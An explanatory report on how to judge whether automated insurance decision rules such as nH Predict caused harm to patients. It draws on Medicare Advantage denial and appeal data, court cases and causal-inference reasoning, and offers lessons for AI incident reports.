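# How to show that an automated decision rule caused harm: evidence from insurance coverage denials and lessons for AI incident reports

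## Automated coverage decisions and the problem of cause

Health insurers and public agencies often use a decision rule to help decide who gets care or benefits. A decision rule is a fixed procedure, which may be as simple as a cap on visits or as complex as a machine-learning score. When someone fares badly after a refusal, a family, a regulator or a court may want to know whether the rule caused the bad outcome. People who collect incident reports, which are records of harmful or nearly harmful events linked to an AI system, face the same question. Much of the evidence comes from American health insurance, where nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, has drawn lawsuits and a Senate inquiry.

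In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who lived alone, was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported her case for the news outlet STAT in 2023, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth's product nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Medical notes from that month put her pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. While she fought the decision, she spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment. She died shortly before Christmas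 2022.

Some of this is well established. The cut-off came when the tool had predicted she would be ready, and the evidence connecting the two goes beyond timing. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction in asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth says that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, and Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case. The judge found the decision wrong, and Walter lost money she should have kept.

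It is unclear whether the cut-off worsened her health. Her treatment continued for weeks after the insurer stopped paying, and no one has compared her recovery with how she would have recovered if the insurer had kept paying. She died three and a half years later, and Ross and Herman report the death without linking it to the denial. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI-related harms, nonetheless lists her on its *Frances Walter* page as "harmed by" Incident 501, based on one report. That label is fair for her savings, but there is no evidence for or against applying it to her health.

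### How an insurer reviews care

Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether care is necessary enough to pay for. It is called prior authorization when the insurer must approve the care before it starts. Insurers use prior authorization to reduce unnecessary or low-value care and hold down costs, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health-policy research organization KFF. KFF counts nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare. In 2026, 95% of enrollees are in a plan that requires approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely requires prior authorization.

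A plan can review coverage requests itself or hire a contractor. The US health department's inspector general examined 19 Medicare Advantage organizations and found that NaviHealth had processed half of their requests for nursing facility admission in June 2024 (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*). When a plan expects to deny care as medically unnecessary, a federal rule requires a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review the decision before the plan issues it (FindLaw, *Organization determinations*). UnitedHealthcare told reporters that clinicians, "not technology tools", make all its final denials (KFF Health News, *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*). Those clinicians work for the insurer and usually do not examine the patient. A recent internal audit covered how the company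 develops its medical policies but did not evaluate how they are applied (Parduhn 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

After a plan approves a patient's admission to a facility, the plan or its contractor keeps reviewing the stay and at some point decides that coverage should end. Ross and Herman found that at NaviHealth, case managers assembled the records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more days or a denial, and a physician reviewer made the final decision. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes ending already approved care as a separate problem from prior authorization, and reports that the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a legal advocacy group, sees it most often in nursing facilities. Insurers can also review care after treatment and refuse to pay for it.

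When a plan ends nursing facility coverage, the facility gives the patient a notice at least two days beforehand, as Medicare's guide *Fast appeals* explains. The patient can then go to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare. A request made on time skips the plan's own reconsideration, according to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*, a page from the agency that runs Medicare. A chart from the Medicare Rights Center (2026), a nonprofit that advises patients, gives the full sequence:

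| Appeal | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Quality Improvement Organization | By noon on the day before coverage ends | By the day coverage ends |
| Second | The same organization, with different staff | 60 days | 14 days |
| Third | Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals | 60 days | No limit |
| Fourth | Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No limit |
| Fifth | Federal district court | 60 days | No limit |

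A patient who stays in the facility past the coverage end date may have to pay for every further day. In *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Huberty (2023), a lawyer who represents older people in Wisconsin, said a decision at the third level of appeal takes anywhere from months to over a year. Huberty described the choice as staying and paying or going home against medical advice.

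An investigator needs to know which of these a patient chose, because the same denial can change the care or only the bill. Huberty listed nine clients and told the senators that they had kept the same beds, rooms and therapies, and that only the payment had stopped. One stroke patient on the list was an exception. He went home after 134 days, and his doctors attested that he would probably have left weeks earlier if his therapy had not been interrupted during his appeal. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the class action over nH Predict, also stayed in care, and his family paid for nearly a year of it until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

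Appeals reviewers and judges decide whether a patient met the criteria for coverage, not whether losing coverage made the patient sicker. KFF Health News reported that Judith Sullivan of Connecticut could walk only a few feet with help when UnitedHealthcare ended her coverage. She stayed 18 more days, received a bill for $10,406.36, and lost before a judge. Neither her loss nor Walter's win proves whether ending coverage harmed the patient medically. For the same reason, the high share of denials that plans reverse on appeal (95% for nursing facility admissions in the inspector general's sample) is mainly evidence about whether the first decisions were correct.

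Acentra Health, the Quality Improvement Organization for 29 states, came closer to answering the medical question. According to Lipschutz, its review of Medicare Advantage terminations found that 92% of patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when the notice arrived, and 72% were at high risk of decline, injury or readmission if discharged. The second figure is a clinical forecast, so an investigator would still want to know what happened to these patients and how many would have declined even if coverage had continued.

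### Why fixed payments reward restriction

More than half of all people on Medicare now belong to a Medicare Advantage plan. Federal regulation requires these plans to cover Medicare's basic benefits (eCFR, *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*). The government pays the insurer a monthly sum for each enrollee, regardless of how much care that person turns out to need. Huberty put the average cost of a day in a Wisconsin nursing facility at over $300. At that price, a plan that ends a stay ten days early saves about $3,000, or less if it has negotiated a lower rate, and its income for the patient does not fall. The physical therapists' association APTA (2022) quotes the inspector general as acknowledging that this kind of payment can create an incentive to deny care, including some that traditional Medicare would have covered.

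A plan that sends someone home too soon, however, may have to pay for another hospital stay. Nursing homes also benefit from long stays, and Ross and Herman describe decades in which facilities earned large margins by keeping patients as long as possible. A former NaviHealth care coordinator told them that going home earlier suits most patients and lowers the risk of infection. The insurer's incentive to shorten stays is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish whether shorter stays harm or help patients. A shorter stay could injure one patient, spare another an infection and make no difference to a third.

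### Cause as a difference between two outcomes

Most modern work on cause and effect starts from a simple definition. Take one patient and one outcome, say whether she is back in hospital within 30 days, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the insurer ends coverage and Y(0) for the outcome if it goes on paying. Both are fixed in principle before the decision, and statisticians call them potential outcomes. The effect of the cut-off on this patient is the difference:

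Y(1) − Y(0)

If the difference is 1, the cut-off caused her return to hospital. If it is 0, the cut-off did not affect this outcome, and if it is −1, the cut-off kept her out of hospital. Only one of the two numbers can be observed, because the insurer either ends coverage or does not. The other is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person under a stated alternative.

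The counterfactual is often easy to fill in for money. Had Security Health Plan kept paying, Walter would not have owed for those days, and the bill is a fairly good measure of the difference. The counterfactual is harder to fill in for health. Carol Clemens, another plaintiff in the nH Predict class action, entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. *AI-Generated Denials*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, follows the complaint's account that her insurer gave notice of denial after ten days, she went home on January 3, 2024, and three days later she fell and suffered a severe brain bleed. Her doctor had prescribed a stay until at least January 18. Here the denial did change the care, and the harm came quickly. If Y is whether she had a serious fall that week, Y(1) is 1. The denial caused the fall only if Y(0) is 0, meaning she would not have had such a fall in the facility.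 That is plausible, since staff would have been watching her, but it is not certain, because patients fall in nursing facilities too, including several of Huberty's clients and a member of Huberty's family.

The alternative to the denials also needs to be stated carefully. Lipschutz describes a Mrs. S, 82, who received her first termination notice seven days into her stay and fought six denials over about six weeks, at an estimated 20 hours a week. She developed pressure wounds during the appeals. After the last denial she left, the wounds worsened, and surgeons amputated her leg. If the alternative is that she won the last appeal, she would still have had the wounds, and the question is whether the facility would have healed them. If the alternative is that the plan never sent the first notice, she would also have avoided the weeks of strain, and the effect could be larger.

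No one can observe both outcomes for a single patient, but averages over many patients are within reach. The average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E means the average over a group. The right-hand side needs only two averages, and an investigator can estimate each from different people, provided that those people are comparable.

### When denied patients differ from the start

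Comparing patients whom the insurer refused with patients whom it approved gives biased estimates of the two averages when the groups already differed in ways that affect the outcome, a problem called confounding.

In this invented example, frail patients return to hospital 30% of the time and sturdier patients 10% of the time. The insurer refuses 100 people and approves 100. In the table's first row, 80 of the refused are frail and 80 of the approved are sturdier. In the other two rows, 80 of the refused are sturdier and 80 of the approved are frail. Refusal has no effect on risk in the first two rows, but in the third it raises each refused patient's risk by five percentage points.

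| Whom the insurer mostly refuses | True effect of refusal | Back in hospital, of 100 refused | Back in hospital, of 100 approved | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | None | 26 | 14 | Refusal harms (+12 points) |
| Sturdier patients | None | 14 | 26 | Refusal protects (−12 points) |
| Sturdier patients | +5 points | 19 | 26 | Refusal protects (−7 points) |

The third row should worry an investigator most, because a harmful rule there looks beneficial. In all three rows, the gap between the groups equals the effect of refusal on the people refused plus the gap that would have existed if the insurer had refused nobody. In the third row, that is 5 + (−12) = −7.

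Comparing the outcomes of denied and approved patients can make denials look either more or less harmful than they were. HHS OIG found that plans and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for all other enrollees. Nursing home residents tend to be frailer than people who live at home, so a raw comparison would probably overstate the harm from those refusals. It may understate the harm from decisions to end a stay. If reviewers have any success in identifying patients who have recovered, the patients whose coverage they end will do better than those whose coverage they continue, even if ending coverage hurts some of them.

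A lottery would remove the problem, because chance would spread frailer and healthier patients evenly between the groups. Insurers do not refuse care by lottery, so researchers look for a quasi-experiment, a study that uses an accident of policy, timing or assignment in place of randomization.

### Harm on average and harm to one person

An investigator may be asking whether the rule harmed people on average or whether it harmed a particular person. A regulator deciding whether insurers may keep using a tool mostly needs to know the average effect, while Clemens and her lawyers need to know whether the rule harmed her.

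Whether a rule causes harm on average and whether it harmed a particular patient are separate questions. If a rule causes ten patients in a thousand to return to hospital and prevents ten others from returning, its average effect is zero, but it has still harmed ten people. Evidence that a rule does harm on average also does not show that it harmed a particular patient. Suppose 15 in 100 patients return to hospital when the insurer stops paying, and 10 in 100 would have returned had it kept paying. If stopping payment kept nobody out of hospital, it caused five of the 15 returns, but the two rates do not identify which five.

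## What counts of denials, appeals and complaints can show

An investigation usually starts with a complaint. A good complaint establishes what the insurer refused, when, on what stated ground, and what then happened to the patient. A single case can also expose a fault that affects many people. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an unpaid physical therapy claim for $108. When inspectors asked the insurer about it, the insurer found that its payment system had picked the wrong tax number for the provider, and that the same error might have affected 163 other requests.

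An investigator needs counts to establish how often a rule goes wrong. Complaints cannot establish this, because most people who had no trouble never write in, and neither do many who had trouble.

### What a denial rate measures

The HHS Office of Inspector General's (OIG) June 2026 study of nursing facility admissions covered 19 companies, which have about 86% of all Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). OIG found that the companies together refused 12% of requests, and that individual companies refused between 0.4% and 23%. The contractor NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, other contractors refused 9%, and plans that made their own decisions refused 11%.

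NaviHealth may be stricter than the others, but the rates are unadjusted, and it may have handled requests for different kinds of patients. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators find out why the rates vary. The study also counted refusals of admission, while the best-known disputes over nH Predict are about stays that an insurer cut short. The gap in rates is a good reason to ask for NaviHealth's files, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm.

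An insurer's denial rate also depends on how often it requires prior approval. In KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), UnitedHealth has the highest denial rate, 12.8%, and Elevance the lowest, 4.2%. But Elevance handled 3.0 requests per enrollee and UnitedHealth only 1.0. Multiplying the two figures gives about 13 denials per 100 enrollees at each company. The result is also about 13 for Humana, which had 2.2 requests per enrollee and a 5.8% denial rate, and about 36 for Centene, which had many requests and a high denial rate. An insurer could therefore lower its denial rate without denying fewer requests, by requiring approval for routine services that it always approves.

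Denial counts miss part of a rule's effect, because doctors who expect a refusal or cannot spare staff for the paperwork may not request approval at all. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), an evidence guide for policymakers, ranks unsubmitted requests first among the ways prior authorization reduces care, ahead of refusals and switches to cheaper treatment. The denial rate can therefore fall when a rule becomes harsher, if doctors submit fewer requests.

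### How many denials are wrong

Appeals give some evidence of whether denials were correct, but only for the denials that someone appeals. In the nursing facility study, patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and the 95% overturn rate applies only to that 18%. Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports overturn rates of 97% for NaviHealth's denials and 99.7% for UnitedHealth's. Across all services in 2024, KFF counts 4.1 million full or partial denials, or 7.7% of decisions. Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of them, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part.

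These figures leave out the denials that nobody appealed, which are the great majority. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and the insurer overturns 95. Count every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld one as right. Then at least 95 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 9.5%. The other 900 might all have been right or all wrong, so the total could be as high as 995, or 99.5%. If *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal and *v* is the share of appeals that succeed, the limits are:

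lowest possible share = *a* × *v*

highest possible share = *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*)

The nursing facility figures give a range of 17% to 99%, and KFF's figures for all services give 9% to 98%. To narrow the range, an investigator has to make an assumption about the unappealed denials or examine them.

| What the investigator assumes or finds about the 900 unappealed denials | Wrongful denials among all 1,000 |
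|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 to 995 |
| They are wrong no more often than the appealed ones | 95 to 950 |
| They are wrong exactly as often as the appealed ones | 950 |
| Independent reviewers find 10 wrong in a random 100 of them | About 185 (roughly 140 to 250, allowing for chance) |

The assumption in the second row is reasonable, since AcademyHealth notes that patients who appeal tend to have stronger cases, but it lowers the ceiling by only 45 denials. It could also be false, because denials often arrive when patients are least able to fight them. If the sickest patients don't appeal, their denials may be wrong at least as often as the appealed ones.

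People who treat a 95% overturn rate as a 95% error rate are relying on the third row, usually without saying so. The plaintiffs in the class action over nH Predict make a similar leap when they allege a 90% error rate based on reversed denials. An error rate for a decision rule also has to count approvals. Even if every denial in the nursing facility study had been wrong, wrongful denials would have made up only 12% of the decisions. And because nH Predict forecasts a number of days, the natural measure of its error is the difference between the forecast and the days of care a patient needed, which overturned denials do not measure.

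The fourth row adds evidence, and HHS OIG did something close to it for its 2022 report. Its staff randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They kept 247 after screening. Coding experts checked the requests against Medicare's coverage rules. Where medical need was in question, a physician read the records, and a panel of three physicians had to agree that the care was necessary for the case to count as a wrongful denial. OIG estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%.

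The companies had reversed every one of those denials that was appealed, where the request had met the rules. But most patients had not appealed, so after three months the companies had reversed only about a fifth of all the denials of requests that met the rules. The success rate on appeal for these denials was therefore 100%, while the share of denials that were wrongful was about 13%.

The 13% figure should not be applied to nursing facility stays in 2024 or 2026. It covers many kinds of care, from scans to walkers, and the reviewers saw only the records that the insurers supplied. Many of the denials in the sample also came from insurers' own criteria, which were stricter than traditional Medicare's. Since 2024, according to KFF, a federal rule has required plans to use traditional Medicare's criteria.

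Even the 9.5% floor depends on what "wrong" means. KFF points out that an insurer may overturn a denial because the first request lacked a document. The patient qualified for the care, but the reviewer may have decided correctly on what was in the file. Such a case should count in an investigation of whether patients lost care they were entitled to, but not in one of whether the rule decided wrongly. Overturn rates also vary between companies, from 14% to 86% in the inspector general's companion study of inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). Differences that large may reflect how companies handle appeals as much as how well they decide the first time.

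### Wrongful denials and harmful denials

A wrongful denial may do the patient no harm. For example, the patient with the $108 therapy claim had already received the therapy, and the provider was waiting to be paid.

In other cases it is harder to tell whether a denial caused harm. One company in the HHS OIG sample allowed each person a single walking aid every five years. It refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within that time, although the physicians judged that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. The rule caused the denial, since the company cited the cap as its reason. Whether the denial caused an injury depends on facts that HHS OIG does not report, such as whether the patient fell or bought a walker. In another case a company delayed a CT scan by five weeks for a patient with endometrial cancer. The scan was needed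 to stage the disease, so the delay could have been serious if the cancer had spread, but otherwise might have made no difference.

A denial can also be correct and still do harm. Medicare does not pay for a nursing facility stay when the patient needs only help with washing and dressing. A plan can properly end coverage for such a person, who may then go home alone and fall.

Prior authorization can harm patients even when the insurer approves the treatment. *Combatting Prior Authorization Misconceptions*, a brief from the American Medical Association (AMA), cites a cohort study of treatments for rheumatoid disease in which insurers eventually approved 96% of requests. Patients still waited longer for treatment and used more steroids. An audit that looked only for wrongful denials would have missed these patients. However, the AMA campaigns against prior authorization, and a cohort study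 may not be enough to support the brief's claim that the requirement "led to" the longer waits and steroid use.

### What patients and doctors report

Survey researchers do ask people directly about harm. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a Commonwealth Fund report, draws on interviews with 4,589 privately insured adults under 65 between July and October 2025. One in five said that an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year. Among those with a prior authorization denial, 41% said it delayed care and 28% said a health problem got worse because of it.

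To say that their health got worse "because of it", respondents had to judge how they would have fared with the treatment, which few are in a position to know. One in five people whose insurer refused to pay for care they had already received also blamed the denial for worse health. Some may have put off later care for fear of another bill, as several members of the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups did. Others may have been ill anyway and linked the two. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is better evidence of delay, which people can observe, than of the effect of delay on their health.

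The survey also helps explain why many denials go unappealed. About half of the respondents with a denial had challenged it. Many of the rest thought an appeal would make no difference or doubted that they had the right to one, so their not appealing is weak evidence that the insurer was correct. Of those who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% won the care their doctor had recommended and another quarter won approval for something else. Challenges therefore succeeded much less often than in Medicare Advantage, where people appeal a smaller share of denials.

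In a 2025 American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,000 practicing physicians, 26% said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay, permanent impairment or death. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 8% said it had led to a patient's disability, permanent bodily damage or death.

The 26% is the share of doctors who recall at least one such event, not the share of patients who experienced one. The same doctors complete an average of 40 requests a week, or roughly 2,000 a year, so a doctor who saw one serious event in five years would have seen one per 10,000 requests and would still count toward the 26%. Doctors also see what happens to their own patients and may recognize a dangerous delay when a patient would not. But they dislike the process, and AcademyHealth cautions that physicians are not neutral when surveyed about a policy they oppose. The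 survey makes it very likely that some patients have been seriously harmed, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

### The review of 25 studies

*Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025), by researchers at Johns Hopkins, systematically reviews 25 American studies. Prior authorization was associated with worsening disease, preventable hospital stays, longer stays and lower rates of disease-free survival. Eleven of the studies concerned psychiatric illness or substance use and linked prior authorization to interrupted treatment and relapse, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025).

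Neither the review's abstract nor the university's account states how many of the 25 studies could separate cause from association. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes most of them as retrospective and relatively small, and the reviewers concede that such studies "do not adequately quantify the harm". Retrospective data can still support a causal conclusion if the study is well designed. Some of the evidence came from the removal of restrictions, after which more patients started treatment and fewer relapsed or made emergency visits. That is more persuasive than a comparison of patients who faced a restriction with patients who did not, though other things may have changed at the same time.

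The reviewers were also looking for harmful effects, so the 25 studies don't show how much evidence there is on each side. On buprenorphine, a medication for opioid addiction, AcademyHealth cites one study in which prescriptions rose after state Medicaid programs dropped prior authorization, and a larger analysis of 23 states that found no substantial overall change. The review makes a reasonable case that prior authorization harms some patients in some fields, but it doesn't give a rate of harm that an investigator could apply to an insurer.

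### Multiplying a delay by a published risk

Without outcome data, a rough way to estimate harm is to multiply the length of an insurer's delay by a published risk per week of delay. For cancer, the usual source is *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 34 studies with about 1.27 million patients. Each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.06 to 1.08, meaning a death rate 6% to 8% higher than that of patients who did not wait.

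Suppose an insurer delays 1,000 breast cancer operations by one week each. The ratio for breast surgery is 1.08 per four weeks of delay, so for one week it is the fourth root of 1.08, or about 1.02. Hanna and colleagues assume that 12% of patients die without any delay. Multiplying 12% by 1.02 adds about 0.2 percentage points, or two deaths. The confidence interval around the ratio gives a range of one to four deaths.

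The calculation treats the ratio as the effect of waiting. All 34 studies looked back at patients who had waited for different lengths of time, so confounding is a risk. Doctors postpone surgery for people who are too frail for it, which would make delay look more dangerous than it is. CancerNetwork's *Delays in Cancer Treatment Associated With Increased Mortality Rates* reports that the researchers acknowledged this problem. Delay can also look less dangerous than it is, because patients with aggressive tumors are often treated first and die sooner anyway. Hanna and colleagues included only studies that accounted for age, cancer stage, treatment, and other illness or general fitness, which reduces the confounding but doesn't eliminate it.

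The one-week figure also depends on Hanna and colleagues' assumption that risk rises by the same proportion with every extra week. The waits in the studies generally ran from three or four weeks to 16, so the data give little direct information about whether a two-week wait is worse than a one-week wait.

The choice of source matters even for long delays. The 2020 ratios from Hanna and colleagues, compounded over 12 weeks, imply a death rate 26% higher for breast surgery and 19% higher for both colon and lung surgery, although the lung result was not statistically significant. Three meta-analyses from 2025, one for each disease, estimated the effect of a 12-week treatment delay. *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* estimates a 39% increase, and *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* estimates 47%. *No detectable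 impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* estimates 1%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In all three, at least 90% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. An investigator who used the 2020 ratio for lung surgery would blame an insurer for an increase in deaths that the 2025 meta-analysis did not detect.

The calculation also requires the delay that the insurer caused, which may be shorter than the patient's whole wait. A study by Kyle and Keating, which AcademyHealth describes, measured this delay well for Medicare patients who were already stable on oral cancer drugs when their plan imposed a new prior authorization requirement. Compared with similar patients whose plans did not add one, the requirement delayed their next refill by about ten days on average. But Hanna and colleagues studied waits before treatment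 begins, not gaps between refills, so multiplying ten days by their ratio would give a meaningless number. Their ratio also doesn't apply to the patient who waited five weeks for a CT scan, because endometrial cancer was not among the seven cancers in the analysis and a late scan does not always mean late treatment.

Hanna and colleagues meant their ratios for planning. They estimated, for instance, that delaying surgery by 12 weeks for every breast cancer patient over a year would lead to 6,100 extra deaths in the United States. An investigator can likewise use the ratios to decide which of an insurer's delays to examine first. To find out whether those delays caused deaths, the investigator needs outcomes for the insurer's own patients and for a comparable group who did not have to wait.

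## Defining the comparison and showing that the rule changed decisions

To choose a comparable group of patients, an investigator has to decide what those patients should have faced instead of the rule. Asking whether "the algorithm" caused harm doesn't specify that alternative. Instead of applying the rule, the insurer might have paid for whatever doctors ordered or had its own nurses and physicians decide each case. It might also have kept the score but set a looser threshold, or shown the score to staff only as advice. The same rule can look very harmful compared with one of these alternatives and nearly harmless compared with another.

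### Harm compared with what

In this invented example, an insurer always ends nursing facility coverage on the day a score predicts, which is too early for 60 of every 1,000 patients.

| Alternative to the strict rule | Cut off too early under the alternative | Extra early cut-offs due to the rule | Who needs this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review of stays | 0 | 60 | A legislator deciding whether insurers may review stays at all |
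| Human reviewers without the score | 50 | 10 | A regulator deciding whether to ban the score |
| The same score as advice | 40 | 20 | A regulator deciding how staff may use the score |
| The same score with a looser threshold | 35 | 25 | A designer choosing the threshold |

A critic could truthfully report that the rule cut off 60 patients too early, even if the insurer's reviewers would have cut off 50 without it. The figure of 60 includes harm that any kind of review would cause and leaves out any benefits of review, such as sparing patients long stays they did not need.

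Medicare's administrators accept that plans may review care, and they told Ross and Herman that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. To enforce that rule, they need to compare decisions that strictly follow the prediction with decisions that treat it as advice. They would need a comparison with reviewers who see no prediction to justify banning the algorithm. A designer can change the threshold, the display or the instructions to staff, and so needs comparisons that vary one of these at a time.

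A patient needs to compare the decision she received with the one her plan owed her. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the surviving claims in the class action over nH Predict depend on UnitedHealth's written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. These plaintiffs therefore need to compare their denials with the decisions clinicians would have made on the same files. The clinicians might have ended coverage on the same day, in which case the plan would have broken its promise without changing the result.

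The choice of comparison matters because NaviHealth may have used the same tool in two ways. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm itself was helpful, but complained that managers began to treat its predicted discharge date as a target after Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought the company in May 2020. If they are right, comparing patients with and without nH Predict would miss the change they objected to. It would be better to compare decisions made when the prediction was a guide with decisions made when it was a target.

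### The chain from score to outcome

A score usually affects a patient's health through several steps. The tool produces the score, a reviewer responds to it, the insurer denies coverage, the patient goes without the care, and her health suffers. Suppose that a new score raises the denial rate by 10 percentage points, that 40% of the additional people denied go without care, and that going without raises their risk of returning to hospital by 5 points. The effect on all patients is

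0.10 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. Among 10,000 patients there would be 1,000 more denials, 400 more people without care and 20 more returns to hospital.

An effect this small is hard to detect from outcomes alone. If 15% of patients return to hospital anyway, a study would need about 500,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 points. It would need only about 220 in each group to detect a rise in denials from 12% to 22%. So it makes sense to test first whether the score affected decisions. If the score changed neither decisions nor care, it did not harm the patients' health, even if they fared badly.

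Multiplying the links gives the right answer only if each number describes the people affected by the previous step, so using numbers from elsewhere can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that half of the 1,000 additional people denied have money or family to help them. Only 10% of this half go without care, and doing so raises their risk of returning to hospital by 1 percentage point. In the other half, 70% go without care, and doing so raises their risk by 9 points. The averages are still 40% and 5 points, so multiplying them still gives 20 more returns to hospital. The true number is 32, because the people most likely to go without care are also the people harmed most by going without it.

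Like any average effect, the product also nets out changes in opposite directions. If a score leads reviewers to refuse 500 patients they would have approved and approve 500 they would have refused, the calculated harm is zero even though 1,000 decisions changed.

Some effects of the rule occur without a denial. NaviHealth told case managers, in a training document that Ross and Herman obtained, to discuss the algorithm's predictions twice with patients and with the clinicians at the nursing home, starting on the first visit. A family that hears a predicted discharge date early may arrange to leave by then and never contest anything. Other patients keep their care but are harmed by the bill or by weeks of appeals. An investigator who counts only disputed denials followed by missed care will overlook both groups.

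### What nH Predict takes in and returns

A case manager using nH Predict enters the patient's main diagnosis and other medical problems and answers a series of prompts, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The tool also uses age and living situation. It finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and returns a six-page report. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates the length of stay, the likely gains in function, the intensity of therapy, the risk of going back to hospital, and the help needed at discharge, and reports where similar patients went afterward. Former employees said NaviHealth ran the tool in the hospital and again after the patient reached the nursing facility.

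The predicted length of stay reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman. People also leave because their money or insurance runs out. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the database includes other Medicare Advantage members' care, so some of those past stays probably ended when an insurer stopped paying. The tool could therefore accurately predict when people leave even if they aren't ready to leave then.

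In the lawsuit, UnitedHealth Group stands by NaviHealth's statement that the tool makes no coverage decisions. It says its physician reviewers, called medical directors, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. The court has left the dispute over this account for later in the case.

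Even if the company's account is accurate, the score could still affect when coverage ends. According to the same memorandum, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's need for care and either extend the stay or refer the case to a physician. The coordinator has the final say over the schedule. For example, a patient might stop meeting Medicare's criteria on day 12. If the score leads the coordinator to schedule a review for day 15 instead of day 22, coverage might end on day 17 instead of day 24. Payment would then end a week earlier because of the score, even if the physician never saw it and was right to deny coverage.

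At least one physician did see a prediction, because the medical director in Frances Walter's case cited it. That was in 2019, for a different insurer and before UnitedHealth owned the company. The medical director may also have cited the number without being influenced by it. Whether it influenced the decision depends on what the medical director would have decided if the report had shown, say, 25 days instead of 16.6.

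### Do payments end on the predicted day?

If staff treat the predicted date as a deadline, payments should end on it more often than they otherwise would. Some would end on that date anyway, because forecasts are sometimes exactly right. An investigator can estimate how many by running the tool on patients from before the insurer adopted it, when no reviewer could have seen its prediction. Suppose that payment ended on the predicted date for 60 of every 1,000 earlier stays and now does so for 150 of every 1,000. About 90 per 1,000 would then need an explanation other than the tool's accuracy.

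The days before and after the predicted day also help distinguish a forecast from a deadline. If the forecast is accurate but nobody follows it, endings should rise gradually toward the predicted day and fall gradually after it. If it acts as a deadline, endings should spike on that day, or on the day of the next scheduled review, and then be fewer than expected in the following days, because stays that would have run a little longer have already stopped.

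Other deadlines can produce similar spikes. In traditional Medicare, patients start to owe a large daily copayment on day 21 of a benefit period. *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) used that jump to estimate how the charge affects length of stay. Where a plan has a similar charge, many patients have a reason to leave on day 20, and a tool trained on such patients will often predict about 20 days. Their stays would match the prediction even if nobody at the insurer looked at it. The test is more convincing for patients whose predicted date is far from any such threshold. It should use the day the insurer stopped paying, because patients who appeal or pay with family savings can stay in the facility longer.

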